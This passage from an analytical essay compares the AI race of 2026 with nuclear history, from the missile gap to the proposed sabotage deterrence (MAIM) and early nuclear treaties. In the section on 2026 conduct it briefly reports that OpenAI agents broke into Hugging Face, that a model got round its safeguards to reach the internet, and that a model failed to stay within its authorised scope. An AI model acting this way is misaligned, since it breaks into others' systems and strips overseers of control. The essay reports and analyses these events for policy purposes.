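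Hardly anyone else left. Rotblat (1985), in *Leaving the bomb project*, recalled that most colleagues he asked wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He also remembered Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This is one man's memory, published four decades later, but it fits what others heard in 1945. Ord repeats Leó Szilárd's account of meeting James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, who said Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. In July 1945, Szilárd and 69 others petitioned President Truman to give Japan a proper chance to surrender before the bomb was used. The petition went through Byrnes and never reached Truman.

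The war with Japan was a real reason to continue, and many people at Los Alamos sincerely believed in it, but they had started because of the German threat. By the time that threat disappeared, most of the money had been spent, the factories were running, and nobody had decided what would count as a reason to stop.

### How the Soviet Union caught up

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. A year earlier, the CIA had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. American officials had overestimated the Germans and then underestimated the Soviets, so governments do not always exaggerate their rivals.

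Spies account for part of the surprise. According to Ord, they sent Moscow perhaps 10,000 typed pages, and historians often estimate that this saved the Soviet programme one to two years. Without it, the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years instead of four. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of Britain's bomb research in September 1941, at about the time American scientists first saw it. In March 1943 the Soviets learned from spies that a reactor makes plutonium and that plutonium can power a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist at Los Alamos, later described the plutonium bomb's design to them in detail.

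Some of the leaks were harder to stop. Soviet scientists guessed that the United States was working on a bomb because well-known physicists had stopped publishing in journals. In August 1945 Groves published an official report on the project, partly to define what scientists could safely discuss. Its first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which a by-product of fission absorbs the neutrons that keep a reactor going. The editors cut that sentence from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and concluded from the cut that the problem was important.

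The bombing of Hiroshima also showed that an atomic bomb was possible. Until then, any government that paid for a huge programme risked getting nothing, and the Soviets expanded theirs as soon as that risk was gone. AI developers benefit from each other's successes in the same way. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that a model trained to reason at length before answering did much better at mathematics, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable open-weight model four months later.

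The United States did not widen its lead after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union followed in 1953 with a device that got most of its power from fission, and in 1955 with a true hydrogen bomb. China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb three years later, a step that had taken the United States seven years.

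Ord guesses that even if an AI developer had security as tight as Los Alamos's, its key ideas would leak within two months to two years of a breakthrough. He acknowledges that Soviet spies had unusual advantages, because the Soviet Union was then an American ally and many educated people in the West sympathised with communism. But AI developers have other weaknesses, since they hire each other's staff and sell their products to anyone. If open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, as AISI estimates, leads in AI are already near the short end of Ord's range, even without spying.

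### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a warhead to America in half an hour. That autumn it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. An internal CIA history (1975) dates the "missile gap" controversy from the special estimate that followed, in which American analysts judged that the Soviet missile had "an extremely high priority" and might already be a crash programme. Politicians and journalists compared predicted Soviet totals with planned American ones and concluded that the United States was falling dangerously behind. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960.

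The Air Force's intelligence chief had predicted that the Soviets would have fifty of these missiles by the middle of that year. They had four, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare. The missile they had tested was too cumbersome to be a practical weapon, and they were waiting for a better one. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

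In January 1961, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, went through the new satellite photographs himself and found no Soviet launchers, though they were big enough to show up clearly, according to Military Wiki. By September the official American estimate was at most 25 Soviet missiles. In *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"*, the CIA concedes that from 1957 to 1960 it "grossly overestimated" how many the Soviets would have. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but came closer on these missiles, which suggests that the American error lay in the assumptions, since a country that can build a weapon quickly doesn't always choose to.

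The correction did not stop the American build-up. The United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in place by 1967. That year McNamara said it would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known the Soviets' plans. By then the Soviet Union had begun its own build-up, and it overtook the American total around the end of the decade. The imaginary gap helped start the real competition, but it was not the only cause, because the humiliation of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 gave Moscow another reason to build.

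Something similar could happen with AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that the leaders of a government AI project might take risks that make a catastrophe more likely if they wrongly believe they are in a close race. It adds that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress, and proposes a dedicated intelligence staff to track smuggled chips, important researchers and the electricity used by Chinese data centres.

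That would be money well spent, but the question is harder than McNamara's. He could count launchers, whereas a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are computing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes the same point about counting, and adds that even direct tests of AI systems are imprecise and often wrong. However, anyone can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, while nobody in 1960 could buy and test a Soviet missile. Outsiders are likely to make their worst mistakes about unreleased models and about what the other government wants.

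### What the companies compete for

Ord doubted that AI would repeat the history of the bomb. He wrote in 2022 that the world was not on the brink of total war and that AI was not a weapon, so he hoped there would be no similar race. Four years later, most people in the industry assume there is a race but disagree about where it will lead.

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists several goals: AGI, AI that improves itself, the best researchers, the best model, or just the highest score on a test. Most of these have no finish line, but a developer whose models speed up its own research might steadily pull away from everyone else.

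The companies watch each other. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI also says that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It says it would prefer an industry in which many companies can succeed to one with a single winner. Any company could easily say that. The admission about competitive disadvantage is more informative, because a company gains little by telling its investors that caution hurts its position.

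The contest between the United States and China is separate from the race among companies, though company heads often conflate the two. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage saying that the US–China race for dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. On this view, the actual race to AGI is mainly among companies based in the United States.

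American politicians in both parties treat it as obvious that the country is in an AI race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who said that America "has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell, who agreed that she wanted to win. The paper argues that this way of talking has led the country to give up safety rules at home. Companies also appeal to the race. *Against racing to AGI* notes that OpenAI has opposed rules on the use of copyrighted material because they might hurt America's chances against China. That argument could be correct, but OpenAI gains from it, so somebody without a stake in the answer ought to check it.

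### Whether Beijing wants the same thing

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Chinese policy documents somewhat support this. In August 2025 China's cabinet published a plan called "AI Plus". Its targets are for how widely industry and the public should use AI by 2027 and 2030, and it sets no date for AGI. Officials would be unlikely to put so much effort into getting AI into factories and hospitals if they expected one invention to decide everything.

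Beijing's restrictions on imports of Nvidia's H200 chips are better evidence of what it believes about AI than its plans are. If it thought superintelligence was two years away and that the first country to build it would rule the world, it would surely have let the chips in.

Some evidence does suggest that China is racing. China's 2017 national AI plan aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. *The three main doctrines* cites a Bank of China announcement of a trillion yuan in investment, and a report that Beijing told leading AI specialists to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Some Chinese companies also share their American competitors' goals. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named AGI as his goal, and Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that his company's ultimate aim was superintelligence.

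The shortage of chips makes it harder to tell whether China is racing. If Huawei can produce only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, as Chris McGuire estimates, then a Chinese government that badly wanted to race would look rather like one that didn't, because neither could train the largest models. Officials who can't win the race to superintelligence this year may sensibly spend the year on factories and domestic chips. China's refusal of the H200s counts, for now, against the idea that it wants to race, but a government planning for the 2030s might accept a delay today to be independent later.

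China is competing with the United States over AI in a broad sense, as it does over cars and batteries, and it wants to be able to do without American suppliers. No one has proven that its leaders are trying to build superintelligence first. American policy may influence whether they try. If Chinese officials hear the US president say that whoever wins AI wins everything, they have a reason to start taking the idea seriously.

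### Conduct in 2026

Some events in 2026 are what someone who sees AI development as a race would predict. In February Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic would not have needed that exception if it had expected its rivals to pause too.

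President Trump has consistently treated AI as a race. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his boast that the United States leads China and everyone else. In September, as the heads of AI companies began to ask for a slower pace, he said the country would not put on the brakes.

Other conduct fits the description of a race less well. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It paused again in September, when a model got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Siegler compared the mood in August to a Formula One race under a yellow flag, when the drivers slow down and nobody may overtake.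 He noted that the companies, unlike the drivers, had no formal agreement.

These pauses are weaker evidence against the race account than they seem. A developer whose model has just broken into the company's own systems has a selfish reason to stop and repair them, even in a race. OpenAI also resumed work soon enough to have GPT-6.2 Astra ready for AISI's tests by December.

Company heads had meanwhile begun to ask for a general slowdown. An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and Dario Amodei followed on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He argues for a slowdown because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, now that AI helps to build AI, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a network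 of hijacked computers, but he offers no calculation to support this guess about future abilities.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them. With today's models, he believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each company, then companies in democratic countries to agree on standards and on limits to the pace of development, and finally governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but the rest of the plan depends on other companies and governments.

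Altman said he agreed, and Elon Musk supported the idea too. Jensen Huang of Nvidia did not, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Nvidia earns its money from the construction that a slowdown would reduce. The laboratories also have financial motives. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, points out that each new generation of models costs far more than the last, so investors may be relieved if the companies agree to spend less. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would hurt its competitors.

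Suspicion about companies' motives can help us judge which promises to trust, but it doesn't settle whether a slowdown is wise. A company that gives something up on its own is more believable than one that asks for a rule binding everybody.

On 30 November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to at least January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked Congress for a law. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if progress on security was too slow. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are to follow. Smaller experiments continue and will make up some of the lost time.

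Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on stronger ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. He compares the wait to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which absorb neutrons and so slow the chain reaction. This comparison is better than most between AI and the bomb, because the danger in both a reactor and AI research lies in how quickly each generation produces the next. But reactor operators can measure the neutrons continuously and know how many each fission has to produce for the reaction to run away, and no one has a comparable figure for AI research.

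The wait Anthropic has chosen is also short. If a company trained a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12 per cent, and a 90-day wait by at most 75 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

OpenAI answered within hours. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate this score differently, so companies' scores are hard to compare.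 Altman and Brockman also do not specify who would enforce the limits.

Competition law is another obstacle, because companies that agree to slow down together could be accused of running a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. American AI companies may therefore need the government's permission, which the United States and the Soviet Union did not have to seek from anyone when they limited their missiles, and the president is against slowing down.

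Anthropic's delay is the best example so far of restraint that was not forced by an accident, though it is a small one. Investors did not punish the company for it. Its shares rose 16 per cent that day, although a favourable broker's report and its inclusion in a major share index came at the same time.

Amodei still wants to win. He considers a halt impossible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants what he calls a race to the top, in which a careful company gets the others to follow. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practices. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

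Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that its competitors copy both. He thinks this is a bad trade-off if the best safety practices are still far from good enough. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic could also set an example from second place. Like the physicists at Los Alamos, Anthropic is in the race because of what others might do. Amodei says it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade him.

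### Objections to the word "race"

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if there is no race. Governments that hear it become less willing to talk to each other and more willing to cut corners, and may start a real one. The missile gap is a good precedent, because American fears of a Soviet build-up helped justify an American one, and the Soviets then built up in earnest.

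In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre makes a different objection, that "arms race" is the wrong label for a technology with mostly civilian uses. In an arms race, rivals build weapons at an abnormal rate, but armed forces at the time spent only a small part of their budgets on AI. His point about civilian use still holds, but his evidence on spending is five years old, and the hacking models of 2026 have blurred the line between commercial products and weapons.

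Rendall and colleagues object that people who talk about a race usually think only about who comes first. They describe three dangers for a country that joins in: it may lose, it may provoke a war, or it may win and then lose control of what it has built. Earlier arms races carried the first two. In the third case, both countries would lose to the same AI, and it would hardly matter which of them had built it.

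A defender of the word "race" can answer that rivalry exists whatever anyone calls it. If journalists stopped writing about a race, OpenAI would still not know how careful its competitors are, and Chinese companies would still want better models than American ones. Playing down a rival can also be dangerous, as the Soviet test of 1949 showed. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks gentler language would be enough. But it doesn't show that the rivals all have the same goal, or that the first to reach it would keep its advantage, and the case for moving as fast as possible depends on both.

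The two views predict different policies. If China is racing to superintelligence, its government should let in every good chip it can get, concentrate them on a few enormous training runs, and stop its best developers from publishing their weights. If the government mainly wants wide use and independence from foreign suppliers, chips should keep going to many companies, and open releases should continue. Officials have discussed limiting exports of the best models, but on chips they have so far done nearly the opposite of what a race would predict.

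The American side needs a different test, which is whether people change their behaviour when they learn something new about the rival. The news about Germany in 1944 persuaded only one physicist to go home, and the satellite photographs of 1961 did not stop the Minuteman programme. In both cases the rival was no longer the main reason for the work, if it ever had been. If intelligence agencies established that Beijing had no plan to build superintelligence and American companies carried on at the same speed, that would show that China was not driving them and that an agreement with China alone would not slow them down.

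Anthropic's delay will provide some evidence about the contest between companies. If OpenAI or Google releases a much stronger model before January and Anthropic starts training before its safeguards are ready, that will support the view that the companies are racing. If Anthropic extends the delay despite such a release, the pressure to race is weaker than most people in the industry believe.

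## Deterrence: nuclear retaliation and threats to sabotage AI projects

A government that thinks it is falling behind a rival can try to stop the rival instead of trying to catch up. In the late 1940s, some people in the West wanted to stop the Soviet Union by force. Once both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack, neither could attack the other without risking its own destruction. Some strategists now want governments to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to achieving it.

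### How mutual assured destruction works

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each of two rivals could suffer a surprise nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, so neither gains by striking first, however hostile it is. In the late 1960s, Robert McNamara's Pentagon defined "assured destruction" as the ability, after such an attack, to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and wreck half of Soviet industry.

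The weapons that matter most are therefore the ones that would survive a first strike. Both superpowers put missiles in concrete silos and on submarines, and the submarines are very hard to find. If an attacker destroyed 95 per cent of 1,000 warheads, the victim would still have 50, enough to destroy dozens of cities. To avoid retaliation, the attacker would have to destroy almost every warhead at once, and be sure beforehand that it could.

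The victim also has to know that it is under attack and by whom. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radar tracks the warheads, which take about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. No existing defence could stop hundreds of warheads, so the attacker can expect to be hit in return. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list these among seven conditions that make MAD work. Others are that warheads don't launch themselves and that both governments understand the situation.

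MAD deters countries from using nuclear weapons, not from having them. The United States tolerates Russia's thousands of warheads. MAD even depends on both sides being armed, because an attack is suicidal only if the country attacked still has weapons to retaliate with. Wildeford and Delaney note an exception for countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers, for which building a bomb is itself the red line.

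### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD). In *Superintelligence Strategy* they present it both as a prediction of how states will behave and as advice on how to make that behaviour safer.

The argument for threatening sabotage begins with a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence and concludes that it is in danger whether or not the rival can control the system. The rival could use a system it controls to develop weapons that nobody can resist, while a system outside its control threatens everyone. Assurances won't help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give the example of Russia, which would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

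The state then has to find the project. Hendrycks and Khoja think it can, because frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. They also say that most laboratories have lax security. They most want spies to look for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems build their own successors without any human researchers.

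The state then makes threats, which it carries out in stages if the rival ignores them. It might start by spying, then covertly corrupt a training run so that the model performs worse, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. Missile strikes are among the last steps. Each step is a warning of a worse one and leaves the rival time to negotiate.

If all this works, the rival holds back because it expects to lose the project anyway, and both governments have a reason to agree on limits that inspectors can check. To keep the threat credible in the meantime, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave their AI projects exposed by building data centres far from cities, where an attacker could disable one without killing many people, and by not fortifying them heavily. The superpowers also chose to stay vulnerable during the Cold War, when they agreed in 1972 to limit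 their missile defences, which left each open to the other's retaliation.

But MAIM requires the feared weapon itself, the AI project, to be exposed to attack, whereas MAD left cities exposed and kept the weapons safe. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM therefore "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". In his view, peace held because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, but MAIM makes first strikes an official policy.

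Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They write that MAD rests on retaliation and MAIM on pre-emption, and they compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They say they drew the parallel with MAD for teaching purposes. Past attacks by states on each other's nuclear sites are therefore better evidence about whether MAIM would work than the long nuclear peace, which does not support it.

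A 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues, which Hatz describes, is a closer AI counterpart to MAD. States would threaten to retaliate against any attack on their essential AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers could coexist. If that threat worked, it would deter the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. The bombing ended any chance of making plutonium there. Iraq then began a secret and much larger effort to enrich uranium, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. Historians disagree about how useful Osirak would have been for a bomb, since French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. The attack may therefore have led Iraq to replace a monitored programme with a secret one.

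Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian enrichment plant, in 2009 and 2010. It changed their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The United States and Israel probably built it, though neither has officially admitted this. Iran took some months to replace about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program range from almost nothing to about two years. Because Stuxnet killed nobody and started no war, it is the most encouraging precedent for the lower steps of MAIM, though it achieved less than the other precedents.

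The attacks of June 2025 did far more damage. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June. On 22 June American bombers struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and an American submarine fired cruise missiles at a nuclear site at Isfahan. President Trump claimed the strikes had obliterated the sites. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had set back Iran's nuclear programme by months, and the Pentagon later said up to two years. Before the attacks Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors could not establish where this uranium was after the attacks, because Iran suspended cooperation with them. The United States was at war with Iran again in 2026.

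Preventive attacks sometimes end a programme for good. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it. But the bombings of Iraq and Iran mostly delayed their programmes, and afterwards the outside world knew less about those programmes than before. Both problems would probably be worse with AI. A developer whose data centre burns down may still have the model's weights on a portable drive, which is much easier to hide than 440 kilograms of uranium, and its researchers still know how they trained the model. A delay would matter more in AI, though. Iran was in about the same position after a year without progress, whereas a six-month delay could erase a leading AI developer's entire lead.

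None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964, but decided against it. MAIM mainly concerns the United States and China, which could each destroy much of the other.

### When sabotage pays

A simple condition, offered only as an illustration, shows what a government would have to weigh. Sabotage pays when

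*p* × *L* > *C* + *r* × *E*

Here *p* is the chance that the rival's project succeeds, *L* is the loss if it does, *C* is the cost of the attack, *r* is the chance that the attack starts a war, and *E* is the loss from that war. Suppose a government puts *p* at 30 per cent, *L* at 100, *C* at 2, *r* at 10 per cent, and *E* at 200 because the war might turn nuclear. The left side, *pL*, is 30 and the right side, *C* + *rE*, is 22, so the government attacks.

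The condition assumes that the attack stops the project completely. If it only halves the rival's chance of success, the government gains 15 and should leave the project alone. Judging by Iraq and Iran, partial success is more realistic, and an attack on a nuclear-armed rival would then be worthwhile only if the government feared defeat very strongly.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that the threat of sabotage may not deter a rival, because a state that gives up its AI project ends up about as badly off as one that loses it to sabotage. Suppose sabotage works four times in five and superintelligence is worth 100 to the state that gets it. An attempt then has an expected value of 20 before subtracting any losses from failure. Holding back is the better choice only if a failed attempt sets the state back by more than 25,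 which is a lot if sabotage destroys only some buildings and chips.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state determined to build it would have to spend money and time protecting the project, and might avoid an intelligence recursion if its rivals had threatened to attack one. If the state fortified the project and refused to talk, its rivals would at least know its intentions. This is a reasonable case that threats could slow a race and steer it away from the most dangerous methods, but it is weaker than the claim in MAIM's name that malfunction is assured.

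### Objections and replies

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but developers approach superintelligence through many small improvements. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem": if no single improvement is worth a war, a rival can eventually reach superintelligence without provoking one. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a large fleet of AI systems doing research on their own is a usable red line, and that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals, for example, have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how devastating it would have to be, and no cyberattack has brought down the American power grid.

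Vagueness does less harm there because both sides would notice a national blackout, but an intelligence recursion might begin with engineers checking a little less of the AI's work each week. AI already helps to build AI, as Amodei said when he called for a slowdown, and a foreign spy would have trouble telling how much of the work people still do. A treaty could set a clearer limit. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international ban on frontier development, whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. Everyone would know in advance what was forbidden, though the members would still have to detect violations.

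The American nuclear threat also weakens the case for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 version of it as a reason China might not dare to sabotage American data centres. If a vague threat of nuclear retaliation protects the power grid, it probably protects data centres too. Hendrycks and Khoja's example is good evidence that ambiguous threats can deter, but it is therefore also a reason to doubt that anyone would carry out the sabotage they have in mind.

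Critics also doubt that a state would know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the proposal underestimates how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point contrasts superintelligence, which will leave no comparable physical trace, with the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive dust from that test on paper filters, yet some senior American officials still refused to believe that the American nuclear monopoly was over.

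Data centres are large enough to spot, but spotting one doesn't reveal its purpose. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad, so a state that wanted to stop one of them might have to attack a data centre in an uninvolved country. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. That matters less while frontier training needs only a few enormous sites. Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that dispersing or fortifying these sites would take time and money, which might let the rival catch up.

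MAIM also depends on how fast a recursion runs. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks one could run its course in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. They reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if it turns out to be faster. Delaney thinks slow progress would also be a problem, because the leader may never get far enough ahead for its rivals to consider sabotage worthwhile.

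The most serious objection is that a government might strike too early. Rehman and colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which two governments watch each other for an event that neither can recognise. Nuclear deterrence has also had false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was a mistake. If he had been unsure, radar would have settled the question within half an hour. A government that wrongly believes its rival is weeks from superintelligence may have no similar way to discover its error, and the rival's project may become better protected the longer it waits.

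Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for a danger that any race to superintelligence creates. A country like Russia, with a weak AI programme, might prefer outright war to being dominated, whether or not anyone had published a doctrine. They think agreed steps of sabotage would make war less likely. They are right that the fear of domination exists without the doctrine. But they also hope that international norms will become more tolerant of sabotage carried out in self-defence, which would make it easier for a government that had misread the evidence to resort to sabotage.

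In December 2025 Delaney estimated the probability of the prediction coming true, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent. These estimates are one analyst's judgements and are not based on data, but they illustrate how a plan can fail even when each step is more likely than not. Delaney also notes that the resulting balance might not last.

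Two proposals from RAND reverse MAIM's advice. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to conceal, disperse and fortify their own so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends a more resilient AI industry, along with ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. This emphasis on surviving an attack is closer to what stabilised the Cold War. Under these proposals, a concrete roof over a data centre is a reassuring precaution, whereas under MAIM it is a sign of aggression. A rival could tolerate the roof if the project underneath would only make its owner richer, but not if it would let the owner dominate everyone else.

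### Whether a lead could be decisive

For four years the United States had the only atomic bombs, but it gained little control over the Soviet Union. Communist governments took over eastern Europe during those years. In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the land routes to West Berlin, and the Western powers supplied the city by air for almost a year. The bomb didn't stop Stalin from starting the blockade, though it may have discouraged him from shooting down the aircraft.

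One reason is that the Americans had very few bombs: nine in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. A team of specialists needed about two days to assemble one. These bombs could have devastated Soviet cities, but they could not reliably have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe. The threat was also out of proportion to most disputes, so few people would have believed that President Truman would destroy Moscow over a closed road.

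The American bomb did not slow Soviet physicists, and spies helped them catch up sooner. To keep its monopoly, the United States would have had to attack Soviet nuclear plants or convincingly threaten to. Truman never ordered such a preventive attack, though Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for one.

People who expect AI to differ from nuclear weapons think that a lead in AI could grow by itself. AI that can do research might speed up the work on its successor, whereas a bomb doesn't help its owner design the next one. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman's remark about doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". At those rates, a developer that automated its research six months before its rival would gain the equivalent of five or sixty years of ordinary progress. These figures hold only if experiments, chip supplies and factories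 don't slow the research, which nobody has shown.

Mazarr thinks they will. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, and he points out that scientists will still have to validate discoveries and factories will still have to make the products. The Modern War Institute essay cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who finds that widely useful technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread, and that a country's ability to absorb them often mattered more than who invented them. Rivals may also be able to steal the leading model. These are good reasons to doubt that a lead would quickly bring a broad economic or military advantage, but they are less reassuring about hacking, because a finished model can be used for that without manufacturing anything.

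To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, whoever led in AI would also have to neutralize its missiles. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could do this, because states can keep nuclear command systems off the internet, and an attempt to physically disable the launchers might still leave dozens of warheads. The Modern War Institute essay discusses whether AI could find submarines from slight disturbances in the water, which would undermine MAD. According to the essay, AI would probably also help navies hide their submarines, for example with underwater drones that imitate them. Even a huge lead in AI would not make an attack safe if a few of the rival's submarines stayed hidden.

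Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would almost certainly let a state get its way against any rival, from an overwhelming one, which would let it do so while losing almost nothing. A state with only a decisive advantage might still prefer trading with China to fighting it. China's leaders could hardly count on that restraint, and their beliefs matter as much as the facts. Mazarr reports that most accounts so far suggest Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and don't expect a sudden strategic defeat. If that is right, China has little reason to risk a war over an American data centre, and MAIM does not yet describe Chinese thinking.

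Truman could have preserved the American nuclear monopoly only by bombing another country or threatening to. A government with AI models much better at hacking than anyone else's could try to preserve its lead by secretly sabotaging its rivals' training runs, as Stuxnet sabotaged Iran's centrifuges. That would kill few people and might go unnoticed for months, so the government's leaders could find it much easier to approve.

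## Treaties, inspection and the record of nuclear control

In June 1946, President Truman's government offered to give up the American nuclear monopoly rather than use force to keep it, on condition that no other country could build atomic bombs either.

### The Baruch Plan

The offer grew out of a report that the State Department published that March. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, helped write it. He and his colleagues doubted that inspectors alone could police national nuclear plants, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material. They proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still run safer facilities, such as research reactors, under licence. Cheating would have been easy to recognise, because any nationally run enrichment plant would have broken the rules,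 whatever its purpose.

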